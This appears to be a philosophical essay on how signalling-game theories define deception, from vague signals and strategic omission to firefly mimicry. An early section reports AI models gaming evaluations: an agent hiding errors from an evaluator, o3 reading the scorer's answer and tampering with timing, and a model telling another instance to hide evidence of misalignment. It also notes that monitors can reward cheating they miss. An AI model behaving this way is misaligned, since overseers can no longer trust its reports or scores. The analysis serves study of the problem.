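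The experiments support this response. The researchers varied the evaluator's suspicion and the penalty for hiding errors. In the CUDA task, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula 5/(5 + r) predicts. In the NumPy task, it also switched as predicted, except in four settings. Varying these two factors is close to the intervention that Chen and colleagues ask for as evidence of functional deception.

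On the other hand, the agent never meant anyone to believe anything, and it may contain no model of the evaluator. It has only learned that some courses of action score well. Calling it deceptive may lead people to wrongly expect, for example, that it will find a new way to mislead the evaluator when she closes off the old one. An agent that has merely learned to stop after installing Python won't do that unless someone trains it again. Calling it deceptive also seems to blame the agent for the evaluator's optimism, or for its trainer's decision to show her only the log.

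The forgotten line in the script shows that the definition of deceptive inflation is too broad for arbitrary policies, because it doesn't depend on why a policy looks better than it is. But the theorem covers only policies that training has selected for looking good, and that selection explains their inflated appearance in a way that doesn't apply to the script. Adding a condition that the policy exists because of its apparent return would exclude the script and keep every example in the paper.

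The trained agent that skips NumPy would still count as deceptive, and there is a good argument that it should. When the evaluator was only 10% sure that silence meant success, the same training produced an agent that installed NumPy with a detailed log. So the first agent skips NumPy because the evaluator mistakes silence for success, whereas a lazy agent or a script with a missing line would skip it whatever the evaluator believed.

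### Models that gamed their tests

The objection that the agent has no model of the evaluator is weaker for recent language models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how OpenAI's o3 and other models behaved on programming and research tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring software had already computed. The code also interfered with the timing. An earlier version of o3 gamed the test in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and in every run on one research task whose scoring code it could read.

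METR notes that in older cases, such as an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game in an unintended way, the system knew too little about the game to be aware that it was cheating. After o3 proposed its plan for the fast program, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no in all ten tries. Yet o3 described its tricks in its output, where anyone reading the transcript could find them.

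Someone who reads the transcript has no false belief about the program, so under none of the definitions did o3 deceive her. For someone who sees only the score, the verdicts differ:

- Relative to a policy that attempts the task honestly, o3 shows deceptive inflation, provided that the trick earns a higher score.
- The causal-game definition probably also classes it as deception. A guaranteed score would have removed the reason for the trick, the reader takes the program to be fast, and o3, which wrote the shortcut, shows no sign of sharing that belief.
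- The functional definition gives the same verdict, since a high score is at least a potential gain and the reader's belief conflicts with what o3 says about its own work.
- Skyrms's definition requires a benefit, and METR points out that the model gets no reward for its score on these tests. The behaviour is probably a habit that earned rewards in training. If benefits in training count, this is deception, at least on tasks where the trick occurs systematically and the reader is worse off for relying on the program.
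- On the traditional definition o3 is probably not a deceiver, because a sender who meant to create a false belief would be unlikely to explain the trick in the same transcript.

METR found one behaviour that is hard to classify even as cheating. In a set of programming contest problems, the agent often wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but was unsure whether it should. None of the definitions makes it deception, because it gave nobody a false belief. An intention to cheat is easier to see here, though, than in an agent that quietly skips NumPy.

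A year later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same set-up. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Counting every attempt to cheat as a failure gave about 11 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The gap between 11 and 270 hours suggests how far someone who took the scores at face value could overestimate the model, but it isn't strictly an overestimation error because nobody knows the model's true time horizon.

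METR says that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to tell another instance to hide evidence of misalignment. This is much closer to the traditional definition of deception than anything o3 did in the 2025 tests. An instruction to hide evidence is hard to explain except as an attempt to keep someone from learning the truth, and the amended traditional definition covers making a person keep a false belief. METR does not say whether anyone was misled. OpenAI's legal and communications staff reviewed and approved METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

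The usual remedy would be to have a second model watch for cheating and to penalise the first whenever it is caught. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. The theorem of Lang and colleagues gives a reason to expect this, since the monitor's view replaces the log and training again favours whatever looks good in it. METR's alternative is to use the monitor to find exploits and then repair the scoring code, much as OpenAI's researchers added lines to the robot's scene instead of punishing the robot. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. This would also help classify the behaviour, because a model that finds another way to get an undeserved score is responding to what the evaluator can and can't see, which a script with a missing line does not do.

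## Strategic omission by true but incomplete statements

The agent that skipped NumPy told the evaluator nothing false, but it left a gap in the log, which she filled with a wrong guess. Senders who use words can also leave things out. For example, a man selling a car with worn brakes and a bad gearbox mentions only the brakes. Everything he says is true, but the buyer may end up with a less accurate idea of the car than she had before he spoke.

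In Sobel's model, every set of possible states has a message that means, by common agreement, that the true state is in that set. The message is true if the set contains the true state and a lie otherwise. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. Sobel mentions that one could call a true message that is vaguer than necessary a lie of omission, but he prefers to call it true but not the whole truth. Whether it deceives depends instead on the beliefs it leaves the receiver with.

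The example philosophers have argued about most is a small game from Skyrms's book. They agree on every number in it but not on whether it involves deception.

### The vague signal

Fallis and Lewis tell the game as a story about an imaginary species like the one in their other example, but with a third type of female that is purely aquatic. The three types are equally common. A male who can't tell them apart chooses where to mate. The payoffs, with the female's first, are:

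| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial female | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious female | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic female | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

An aquatic female and her mate both want the water. The other females want the beach, but the male would rather take a terrestrial female to dry land and an amphibious one to the water. If he hears nothing, he should choose the water, which gives him an average payoff of 6.7.

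Now suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, and aquatic females send a different one. The shared signal in effect means "I am terrestrial or amphibious". A male who receives it changes his probabilities from 1/3 for each type to 1/2 for terrestrial, 1/2 for amphibious and 0 for aquatic. His expected payoff is then 5 for dry land, 5 for water and 8 for the beach, so he goes to the beach. Nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. A terrestrial female who sent the aquatic signal would bring the male to the water and get 0, and an amphibious one would get 2.

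Take an amphibious female and apply Skyrms's conditions to her:

- The signal raises the male's probability that she is terrestrial, which is false, from 1/3 to 1/2. On Skyrms's test, that makes it misleading.
- She gets 10, and would have got 2 if he had known her type.
- He gets 8, and would have got 10 if he had known.
- She sends the signal every time, so it is systematic.

Under Skyrms's definition she has deceived him, and by the same reasoning so has every terrestrial female. Skyrms called the signal a half-truth and described the sender as manipulating the receiver. Yet what she said was true, and it ruled out one of the three possibilities.

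### Three cups

Fallis and Lewis illustrate the problem with a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn one over. You turn over the third cup and find nothing. Your probabilities for the three cups move from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, just as the male's did. If the ball is under the second cup, your probability for the first cup has risen even though the ball isn't there. By Skyrms's test, looking under the empty cup has misled you, but you have learned that the ball isn't under the third cup and are closer to finding it.

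The trouble comes from counting any rise in the probability of a false state as misleading. When evidence eliminates one of three or more states, the probabilities of the others must rise, including those of the false ones.

Fallis and Lewis describe other odd results of the test using abstract probabilities, illustrated here with a detective and three suspects, of whom A is guilty. The detective begins with a probability of 1/3 for each suspect, and a clue moves her to 40% for A, 40% for B and 20% for C. By Skyrms's test, the clue misled her because it raised the probability of B, who is innocent. If she then discards the clue and returns to 1/3 each, this also misleads her, because C's probability rises. If she instead keeps the first clue and finds a second, which moves her to 50% for A and 25% for each of the others, that misleads her too, because C's probability rises from 20% to 25%.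 Yet the two misleading clues together raised the probability of the guilty man from 1/3 to 50% and lowered that of each innocent man from 1/3 to 25%.

Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. One measure of accuracy is the Brier rule, which squares the gap between each probability and the truth (1 for the true state, 0 for the others) and adds up the squares, so a lower score is better. The detective's score falls from 0.67 to 0.56 with the first clue and to 0.38 with the second, and dropping the first clue would have made it worse. Another measure is the logarithmic rule, which uses only the probability of the true state and counts how many bits it is from certainty. On that rule, a signal misleads exactly when it lowers the probability of the true state. Philosophers disagree about which measure is best, but on every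 measure they have proposed, the empty cup and the vague signal both make the probabilities more accurate, so the female has withheld something but has not misled anyone.

Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, reached the same verdict with a different argument. The female says something logically weaker than what she knows, which he doesn't consider deceptive: "To tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth." To show that the distinction isn't only a matter of how we use words, he turns to vervet monkeys, which give alarm calls when they see a predator. A male sometimes gives a false call to interfere with a rival's approach. Honest calls keep the others responding, and false calls would undermine the response if they became common. Godfrey-Smith would count as deceptive the uses that exploit a response in this way. In the mating game, terrestrial and amphibious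 females both help to maintain the male's response to the vague signal, and neither exploits the other.

A drawback of the repair is that it also excludes some mimicry from deception. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis later proposed a new account of signal content to count such mimicry as deception again.

### Keeping someone in the dark

One can accept all this and still think that the vague signal deceives, if deceiving doesn't require misleading. In a 1977 article on the intent to deceive, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that one can deceive a person by causing her to have a false belief, letting her continue in one, or preventing her from getting a true one. Carson and Mahon don't count merely preventing a true belief as deception. Carson calls it "keeping someone in the dark", and Mahon speaks of keeping a person ignorant.

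The vague signal clearly prevents a true belief. The signalling definition is less suited to cases where the sender lets a false belief continue. In these games the receiver's starting probabilities match the real frequencies, so he has no initial mistake for the sender to leave uncorrected. Even if he had one, a signal that every type sends would not count as misleading under either Skyrms's test or the repaired one, as in the war game. Deceptive inflation can cover such a case because it compares the evaluator's opinion with the truth rather than with her earlier opinion.

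Chisholm and Feehan have a point about consequences. Because of her omission, the amphibious female gets 8 more and the male gets 2 less than if he had known, and it would make no difference to him if she had achieved this by lying. But their category is too broad. A poker player who hides her cards is also preventing true beliefs for profit, and so was Cicero when its filter removed messages that would have revealed its plans. If all of this is deception, we need another word for what people object to in liars, and most of us already use "deception" for that.

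The seller with the bad gearbox is a harder case, because an omission can mislead the buyer, not just leave her uninformed. Suppose half of all cars of this model have a bad gearbox, and four in five sellers who have one mention it. Of every ten cars, five are sound, four come with a warning and one has a bad gearbox that the seller doesn't mention. A buyer who hears nothing about the gearbox should lower her probability of a fault from 1/2 to 1/6. If the gearbox is in fact bad, the seller's silence has moved her away from the truth, so he has misled her by the accuracy test. But if no seller ever mentioned bad gearboxes, the same silence would leave her at 1/2, and he would only have failed to inform her.

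Fallis and Lewis accept that withholding information can mislead but doesn't always. The example suggests that an omission misleads when the receiver has reason to expect a sender in that position to speak up.

### Kant and universal deception

The verdict on the vague signal matters for Skyrms's argument against Kant, who held that lying would defeat itself if everyone lied whenever it was to their advantage. Godfrey-Smith connects Skyrms's claim of universal deception with the mating game above, while Fallis and Lewis connect it with a modified version. Some modification is needed because the game's aquatic females tell the whole truth, which isn't deception even on Skyrms's definition.

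One modification that would work is to replace the aquatic females with a second pair of types, who have their own compromise mating place and can't use the first pair's. Each pair shares a signal. Every signal then raises the probability of a false type from 1/4 to 1/2 and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense, so everyone always deceives on Skyrms's definition. No one would gain by changing strategy alone. On the accuracy test nobody deceives, because each signal correctly rules out two of the four types.

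According to Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, the signals in Skyrms's games only leave the receiver less informed than she could have been, which Kant would not have called deception. But Fallis also argues that Chisholm and Feehan's sense of the word is important, and that Skyrms has shown universal deception to be possible in that sense.

Fallis and Lewis assume that the receiver responds as though he knew how often each type sends each signal. If accuracy is measured by the logarithmic rule, his average gain in accuracy equals the mutual information between states and signals, which is never negative. The sender can mislead him in some states, but in others the signals must bring him, on average, at least as much accuracy as he loses. No sender can therefore mislead him every time, so if deception requires misleading, no example can show a sender who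 always deceives him. This resembles Lang and colleagues' result about an evaluator who knows the agent's policy.

Universal lying, by contrast, can easily be sustained in equilibrium. Sobel shows that when messages have no direct effect on payoffs, swapping their labels preserves an equilibrium, because the receiver swaps his reading of them too. Any equilibrium in which the receiver's action varies can therefore also occur with a dishonest sender. If everyone in a town says "yes" for "no", every answer is a lie by the accepted meaning of the words, but no resident forms a false belief as a result. Kant's remark was about lying for advantage, though, and liars in such a town gain nothing from it.

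### A vague signal that leans

Fallis and Lewis do find deception in the three-type game when the females use a different signalling system. Terrestrial females say "I am terrestrial" with probability 7/9 and "I am amphibious" with probability 2/9. Amphibious females do the reverse. Aquatic females have their own signal, as before. A male who hears "I am terrestrial" assigns probability 7/9 to terrestrial, 2/9 to amphibious and 0 to aquatic. His expected payoff is 7.8 on dry land and 8 on the beach, so he goes to the beach. He does the same if he hears "I am amphibious".

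When an amphibious female says "I am terrestrial", the male's probability for her true type falls from 1/3 to 2/9. This does not settle whether the signal misleads, since it also eliminates the aquatic type, which is a gain. The scores below are for an amphibious female, and lower is better:

| Male's probabilities (terrestrial, amphibious, aquatic) | Brier score | Bits from the truth |
|---|---|---|
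| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (no signal) | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 (vague signal) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7/9, 2/9, 0 ("I am terrestrial") | 1.21 | 2.17 |

Fallis and Lewis have an argument that does not depend on which measure of accuracy is used. The male's new probabilities are 7/9 for one false type, 2/9 for the true type and 0 for the other false type. Probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 would be more accurate, because they give more to the truth and less to the first false type. But those are no more accurate than 1/3 each, because they give the truth the same probability and put all the rest on one false type, which makes no difference on some measures and reduces accuracy on others. So the male's new probabilities must be less accurate than 1/3 each, and the signal misleads.

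They also argue that the male's error is not accidental, because the system is an equilibrium and the female gets 10 in every state, the most she can get. If she always revealed her type, she would average 4.7. They consider the objection that the females may have ended up misleading anyone only by chance, since the vague system is also an equilibrium, and answer that a large family of equilibria in this game involve misleading signals, not only the one with 7/9 and 2/9.

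That answer isn't fully convincing, because the female also gets 10 under the vague system and the male goes to the beach either way. She has a strong reason to hide her type but no reason to do it by leaning towards the wrong one. Fallis and Lewis concede that under the standard model of evolution the leaning signal becomes neither more nor less common. Their example therefore seems open to the complaint they made about Skyrms's benefit condition.

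Their verdict does agree with Sobel's definition, on which a message is deceptive if the beliefs it produces are a mixture of false beliefs and the beliefs another message would have produced. If the amphibious female had said "I am amphibious", the male would have had probabilities of 2/9, 7/9 and 0. Mixing two parts of those beliefs with five parts of false certainty that she is terrestrial gives 7/9, 2/9 and 0, the beliefs he forms when she says "I am terrestrial", so that message is deceptive.

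If the only other signal available is the aquatic one, the vague signal is not deceptive on Sobel's definition, because the aquatic signal would have led the male to rule out her true type. But if she could have said "I am amphibious" and he would have believed her, the vague signal is deceptive, because it leaves him only half as confident in her true type. In Sobel's framework, the verdict on an omission depends on whether the sender had a credible way of saying more.

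Godfrey-Smith's idea gives a different result here. Fallis and Lewis turn it into a test by asking whether the male would respond differently if females of a given type sent a signal more often. Amphibious females could say "I am terrestrial" every time and the male would still go to the beach, so the test counts the false signal as honest. But if they said "I am amphibious" more than 8/9 of the time, he would start taking them to the water, so the test counts the true signal as deceptive, which can't be right. Gregory McWhirter proposes that a deceiver is someone who uses a signal differently from the rest of the population. On his definition there is no deception in the game either, provided that all the females of a type favor the same signal.

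### What the male does about it

Neither Fallis and Lewis nor Sahbane and colleagues apply the causal-game definition to this game, so the derivation below is new. Someone who modelled the game differently might dispute a step.

The amphibious female who says "I am terrestrial" satisfies the condition on intention when the reference policy is to reveal one's type. If the male were sure to go to the beach anyway, she would get 10 whatever she said and would be content to reveal her type, so she withheld it to get him to go there. She also doesn't believe that she is terrestrial, since she says so while knowing that she is amphibious.

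The remaining condition is that the male believes something false, in the behavioural sense. Any false proposition about her type has to leave out "amphibious", so there are three to check:

- Had he observed that she was terrestrial, he would have gone to dry land.
- Had he observed that she was aquatic, he would have gone to the water.
- Had he observed only that she was not amphibious, he would have combined this with her signal, which rules out aquatic, and gone to dry land.

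He went to the beach, so he did not act as though he had observed any of these. By this test, he believes only that she is not aquatic, because he would have gone to the water if he had observed that she was. That belief is true, so she has not deceived him under the causal-game definition. By the same test, the vague signal is not deceptive either.

The definitions give different verdicts because one is based on degrees of belief and the other on changes in behaviour. The male is 78% sure of something false, which Fallis and Lewis count as a move away from the truth. This makes no difference under the causal-game definition, because the beach is his best choice at any probability between 20% and 80%. Above 80% he would go to dry land, where an amphibious female would get 0. In this game, no female of that type could therefore profit from a signal strong enough to give the male a false belief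 in the behavioural sense.

The causal-game verdict has some merit, because the lean in the signal did not lower the male's payoff. He would have gone to the beach and got 8 after the vague signal too. But the verdict depends on which choices the modeller includes in the game. If the male is also offered an even bet on the female's type, he will bet that she is terrestrial. He would make the same bet if he had seen that she was terrestrial and the opposite bet if he had seen that she was not, so he has a false belief. The female has no stake in the bet, however, so whether she intentionally caused "his decision" depends on whether the bet and the choice to go to the beach count as one decision or two.

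Another game from Fallis and Lewis shows that the same probabilities can lead to the opposite verdict. Here both sexes agree about the best place for each type, but the females have so far developed only two signals:

| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial female | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Amphibious female | 5, 0 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| Aquatic female | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

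Terrestrial females say "I am terrestrial" and aquatic females say "I am something else". Amphibious females have no signal that would bring the male to the water. Saying "something else" brings him to the beach and gives them a payoff of 2, while saying "terrestrial" brings him to dry land and gives them 5, so evolution favours the false claim. When amphibious females make it 2/7 of the time, a male who hears "I am terrestrial" again assigns probabilities of 7/9 to terrestrial, 2/9 to amphibious and 0 to aquatic. This time he goes to dry land. He would also have gone there if he had observed that she was terrestrial, but he would have gone to the water if he had observed that she was not. He believes something false, she doesn't believe it, and she wanted him on dry land, so the causal-game definition classifies her signal as deception.

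Fallis and Lewis agree with that verdict. On Skyrms's definition it isn't deception, because the female would have got 10 if the male had known her type, so she has not benefited by his measure. It isn't deception on Sobel's definition either. "I am terrestrial" at least rules out aquatic, which the other signal leaves open, so the beliefs it produces are not just a diluted version of the other signal's. The verdicts on an amphibious female in the three situations are:

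| Definition | Vague signal | "I am terrestrial", three signals | "I am terrestrial", two signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms | Deception | Deception | Not deception |
| Fallis and Lewis | Not deception | Deception | Deception |
| Sobel | Not deception | Deception | Not deception |
| Causal-game | Not deception | Not deception | Deception |

No two rows are the same. With only two signals, evolution keeps favouring the false claim until amphibious females make it every time. "I am terrestrial" then gives the male probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so it effectively means "I am terrestrial or amphibious" and is no longer misleading by the accuracy test. But the male still takes amphibious females to dry land and gets nothing there, and on the causal-game definition they are still deceiving him.

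### Sharing a channel fairly

All these verdicts concern a single signal in a single state. Martínez (2019), in *Deception as cooperation*, thinks this is the wrong thing to judge, because a signal only makes sense as part of a code. In his view, the female's signals and the male's responses together form a code that turns states of the world into actions, and their joint task is to build one that serves both as well as possible.

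He returns to the game with the vague signal and measures each party's loss as a fraction of the largest payoff, 10. Under the vague system the female loses nothing and the male loses 0.133 on average. In a mirror-image equilibrium, terrestrial females have their own signal and the other two types share one. The male then always goes to his best place and loses nothing, while the female loses 0.533. The best possible compromises lie on a straight line between these two points. At the midpoint the female loses 0.267 and the male loses 0.067, which is half the most that each can lose on the line.

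Martínez gives a code that reaches the middle point. There are three signals, and the male goes wherever the signal sends him:

| | "Dry land" | "Water" | "Beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial female | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Amphibious female | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Aquatic female | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A male who gets the "beach" signal has probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the female is amphibious, his probability for her true type has fallen from 0.33 to 0.3, she gets 10 where she would otherwise get 2, and he gets 8 where he would otherwise get 10. Skyrms's definition makes this deception, although the code treats the two parties as evenly as any code could. Martínez also checks the accuracy test on three different measures, and on all of them the signal misleads. It satisfies Fallis and Lewis's demand that the error be no accident, too, because an amphibious female averages 4.4 under this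 code and the "beach" signal pays her 10, so evolution would make it more common. (Martínez says that the "water" signal is deceptive as well. But it gives an amphibious female the same 2 that she would get if the male knew her type, so on Skyrms's definition she has not benefited.)

Martínez thinks Skyrms's definition of deception captures an important part of what we mean by the word, but he objects to describing what it picks out as manipulation. The male has power over the female too, since he can refuse to go to the beach, and he does so in the equilibrium that suits him best. Martínez argues that either he is manipulating her there or nobody is manipulating anybody in either equilibrium. The vague system conveys 0.92 bits about the female's type to the male's choice of place, exactly as much as the system that is best for him. Both leave out a distinction between two types, but the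 male would only have acted on the one that the vague system leaves out.

The example is weaker evidence against Fallis and Lewis than against Skyrms, because it depends on the uneven 70 and 30. Davis's blog post *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* describes a simpler set of compromises, in which terrestrial and amphibious females reveal their type with some probability and send the vague signal otherwise. If that probability is 1/2, the average payoffs to both sexes equal those at Martínez's middle point. The vague signal then leaves the male with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which is deception for Skyrms but withholding for Fallis and Lewis. The sexes can therefore reach the same fair division without a signal that is deceptive by Fallis and Lewis's definition.

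Fairness also doesn't settle whether a signal deceives, since two card players who cheat each other and finish even have still both cheated. It might make a difference that the male in Martínez's example could have agreed to the code in advance, knowing how often each type would send "beach". But the middle point is not an equilibrium. An amphibious female who had agreed to send "beach" 30% of the time would do better to send it every time, so something other than the game's payoffs would have to make her keep the agreement.

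Davis accepts Martínez's mathematics but still wants to call some signals deceptive. In his example, a public health agency facing a mask shortage recommends that people not buy masks, so that doctors will have enough. If we judge the recommendation only by whether it leads to good actions given the state of the world, it may be exactly right. It looks dishonest only to people who expect the agency to tell them how to avoid disease. Davis thinks we can still distinguish signals designed to reflect the world from signals designed to control other people's actions, whether or not we call the second kind lying.

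Readers who commented on the post looked beyond the single round for what was missing. One pointed out that the agency loses credibility, and with it some influence over what people do the next time it speaks. Another argued that most senders use a signal in a way that reliably helps anyone who takes it at face value, and that a deceiver exploits this pattern. This is close to Godfrey-Smith's account of the vervet monkeys and to the case of the quiet car seller, whose silence misleads buyers only because other sellers speak up. It also explains why listeners can't simply ignore deceivers. If they can't tell who is deceiving them, they have to accept being wrong some of the time, trust everyone less, or spend resources finding out.

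## Camouflage and mimicry

Like the quiet car seller, some predators depend on honest senders. When a male firefly of the genus *Photinus* flies past, a female of the genus *Photuris* may answer with the flash that *Photinus* females use to invite a mate, and eat him when he arrives. Fallis and Lewis quote Skyrms's comment on the case: "I would say that this qualifies as deception, wouldn't you?" Most people would agree, but on the accuracy test that Fallis and Lewis propose to replace Skyrms's own, her flash counts as deceiving the male only as long as few other predators do the same.

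### A signal that two species send

In *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, a blog post about this case, a male exploring a new area finds a mate there with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. Mates flash, so as long as predators don't, a male that sees a flash can be sure a mate is there.

Then one mutant predator copies the flash. A male that sees it is as sure as before that it means a mate, so the probability he assigns to a predator falls from 1/6 to 0 even though a predator is present. His beliefs become less accurate on any measure, the predator gets a meal, and her offspring inherit the habit. This is deception on Skyrms's definition and on the version with the accuracy test.

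Suppose that eventually every predator copies the flash, and that the males' responses adjust to the new frequencies. Of six typical areas, two contain a mate, one contains a predator and three contain nothing. Flashes now come from three of the six, and one of those three is a predator. The scores below are for a male that is facing a predator, and lower is better:

| Male's probabilities | Mate | Predator | Nothing | Brier score | Bits from the truth |
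|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1.06 | 2.58 |
| Flash, one mutant mimics | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | no limit |
| Flash, every predator mimics | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.58 |

The flash now doubles the probability he assigns to a predator, from 1/6 to 1/3. On either measure he knows more than before. If a two-in-three chance of a mate is worth the risk, he still flies over and she eats him.

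The blog post considers only the two ends of this process, but the same arithmetic applies in between. If a share *q* of predators copy the flash, a male that knows *q* and sees a flash assigns probability *q*/(2 + *q*) to a predator. Under the logarithmic rule, the flash misleads him until that probability reaches 1/6, which happens when 40% of predators mimic. Under the Brier rule, it misleads him until 75% do. When the share is between 40% and 75%, the two rules give different verdicts on whether a given female is deceiving him, although her behavior is the same.

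### Accepting the verdict

Fallis and Lewis argue that the flash shifts the probabilities in the same way as the street performer's empty cup. It rules out one state, "nothing here", and leaves the odds between the other two unchanged at two to one for a mate. If the empty cup doesn't mislead the player, then the flash doesn't mislead the male either.

Fallis and Lewis consider two ways out. We could count a signal as misleading even when it makes the probabilities more accurate, but then the empty cup is misleading too. Or we could follow Chisholm and Feehan and count keeping someone in the dark as deception, which Fallis and Lewis decline to do. They accept the result instead, saying that the female is sneaky but that sneaky behaviour isn't always deception. They add that Skyrms himself noticed that one can read the flash as the true message "I am the kind who sends this signal".

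The drawback is that the verdict on one female depends on what the others do. McWhirter's definition, in *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, also depends on the population. As Fallis and Lewis explain it, a sender misuses a signal if a receiver who goes by how senders in general use it gives the true state less probability, and a false state more, than he would if he knew this sender's habits. For the fireflies, the result depends on how we describe the senders. If "predator" is a state that any sender might be in, every sender in that state flashes, so nobody departs from the common practice and nobody deceives. If each *Photuris* female is a sender with habits of her own, a male that knew her habits would be certain she was a predator. He gives that a probability of only 1/3, so she misuses the flash every time.

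Readers of the blog post raised a different objection. One points out that the flash makes the male's probability for a predator more accurate but raises his probability for a mate from 1/3 to 2/3 when it should fall, and he approaches in the hope of mating. Suppose, for illustration, that mating has a payoff of 10, being eaten −10 and the flight −2. Before the flash, the expected payoff of approaching is −0.3, so he stays away. The flash raises it to 1.3, so he approaches and is eaten, for an actual payoff of −12.

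The same reader offers an example in which the deception is obvious. An object lies to the north, south, east or west, with equal probability, and a seeker asks a witness where it is. The seeker knows that two-thirds of witnesses are helpful and name the right direction, while one-third are hostile and name the opposite one. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, and his probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the witness might be hostile. He therefore goes south, even though his probability for the truth has risen.

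The example does count against the logarithmic rule, which the blog post uses and under which the witness informed the seeker. The Brier rule gives the intuitive answer, because the seeker's score worsens from 0.75 to 0.89. But it doesn't help with the fireflies, where the score improves under both rules.

We might instead say that a signal misleads the receiver if it changes his decision in a way that leaves him worse off. By this test the firefly's flash is misleading, but the empty cup isn't, since a player who has to bet on a cup now wins half the time instead of a third. But the test gives an odd answer in the mating game with the vague signal. Without any signal, the male would have gone to the water, where he gets 10 with an amphibious female and 0 with a terrestrial one. With the signal, he goes to the beach, where he gets 8 with either. The test therefore counts the signal as misleading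 when an amphibious female sends it but not when a terrestrial one does, although the message is the same and true in both cases.

### What the flash means

Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, instead separate the information a signal carries from its propositional content, the claim it expresses, which may be false. If the information were the meaning, they argue, the flash would mean "receptive female of your species or hungry predator", and no flash could be false. By the same reasoning, a street vendor's "This is a genuine Rolex" would mean only that vendors say such things.

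They propose determining a signal's meaning from the encounters in which sender and receiver have a common interest. For the fireflies, we set aside the encounters with *Photuris* and look only at how *Photinus* females signal to *Photinus* males. A female flashes when she is ready to mate and stays dark otherwise, and the male approaches a flash. Both benefit when he approaches a female that is ready. So the flash means "I am a *Photinus* female, ready to mate", and it keeps that meaning when a predator sends it.

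It then makes no difference how common the mimics are. Skyrms and Barrett note that most uses of a luxury brand's name may be on fakes without changing what the name means. In some animal species, most alarm calls are false.

They also simulated how an animal might learn to lie. In the first stage, a sender and a receiver learned a code with one signal for "predator" and another for "no predator" by repeating whatever had worked. In the second, a quarter of all rounds had no predator but let the sender try to steal food by giving the predator signal. The sender typically learned to lie only in those rounds. Its lies worked about 90% of the time, and the code still worked for honest signals. When chances to lie were much more common, the lies eventually undermined the code. In experiments by Brandon Wheeler, low-ranking capuchin monkeys similarly gave false alarm calls near bananas, and about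 40% of these calls made the dominant monkeys flee.

Other accounts reach the same meaning by different methods. In Jonathan Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems*, a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, in which each state has its own signal. Shea et al. tie content to the consequences that keep senders and receivers using a signal. Skyrms and Barrett apply this second account to the fireflies. *Photinus* and *Photuris* females both benefit from the flash, but the male benefits only when a *Photinus* sends it. On this account, the flash means "*Photinus*, ready to mate" because only then do both sender and male benefit.

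The accounts can disagree in other cases. Skyrms and Barrett imagine a code for three states in which the sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and switches between signals 2 and 3 in state 3. If the sender uses signal 2 slightly less often than signal 3, signal 2 means state 2 under Birch's rule, even though the sender never uses it in that state. Under Skyrms and Barrett's rule, it means state 3.

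Fallis and Lewis eventually took this route too. In their later paper, they call mimicry a prototypical case of animal deception. They still hold that the male learns a truth, that he is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic, but under their new account of propositional content the signal still misleads him. They also argue that earlier accounts of content give wrong results for some signals.

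They may well have adjusted the theory to fit the verdict on mimicry, since they had considered the same fireflies before and accepted the opposite conclusion. If so, the theory's agreement with that verdict is not evidence for either.

But the change has support beyond the firefly case. Philosophers need an account of how signals can be false anyway, to make sense of "wolf" and "genuine Rolex". Content also separates two cases that the accuracy test can't. The empty cup and the predator's flash shift the probabilities in the same way, but the cup shows that the ball isn't there, which is true, and the flash means that a mate is there, which is false. According to Fallis and Lewis, Shea et al. also treat the vague signal in the mating game as strategic withholding rather than deception.

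The weak point is the inference that a false signal deceives its receiver. In the town where everyone says "yes" for "no", the answers are false but fool nobody. The male firefly isn't fully deceived either, since he assigns only a 2/3 probability to the presence of a mate. A theory of what signals mean has to be combined with a theory of what happens in the receiver.

Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, propose that a trait deceives if its function is to cause, by partly copying a model, the same representational state in the receiver as the model would, but with false content. A predatory firefly's flash puts a male into the state that a real female's flash would. On one theory of representation they consider, a state represents whatever it has the function of responding to. Males evolved this state to find females, so it is false when a predator causes it, even if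 the male accurately estimates the odds that the flash comes from a female.

### A moth on a tree trunk

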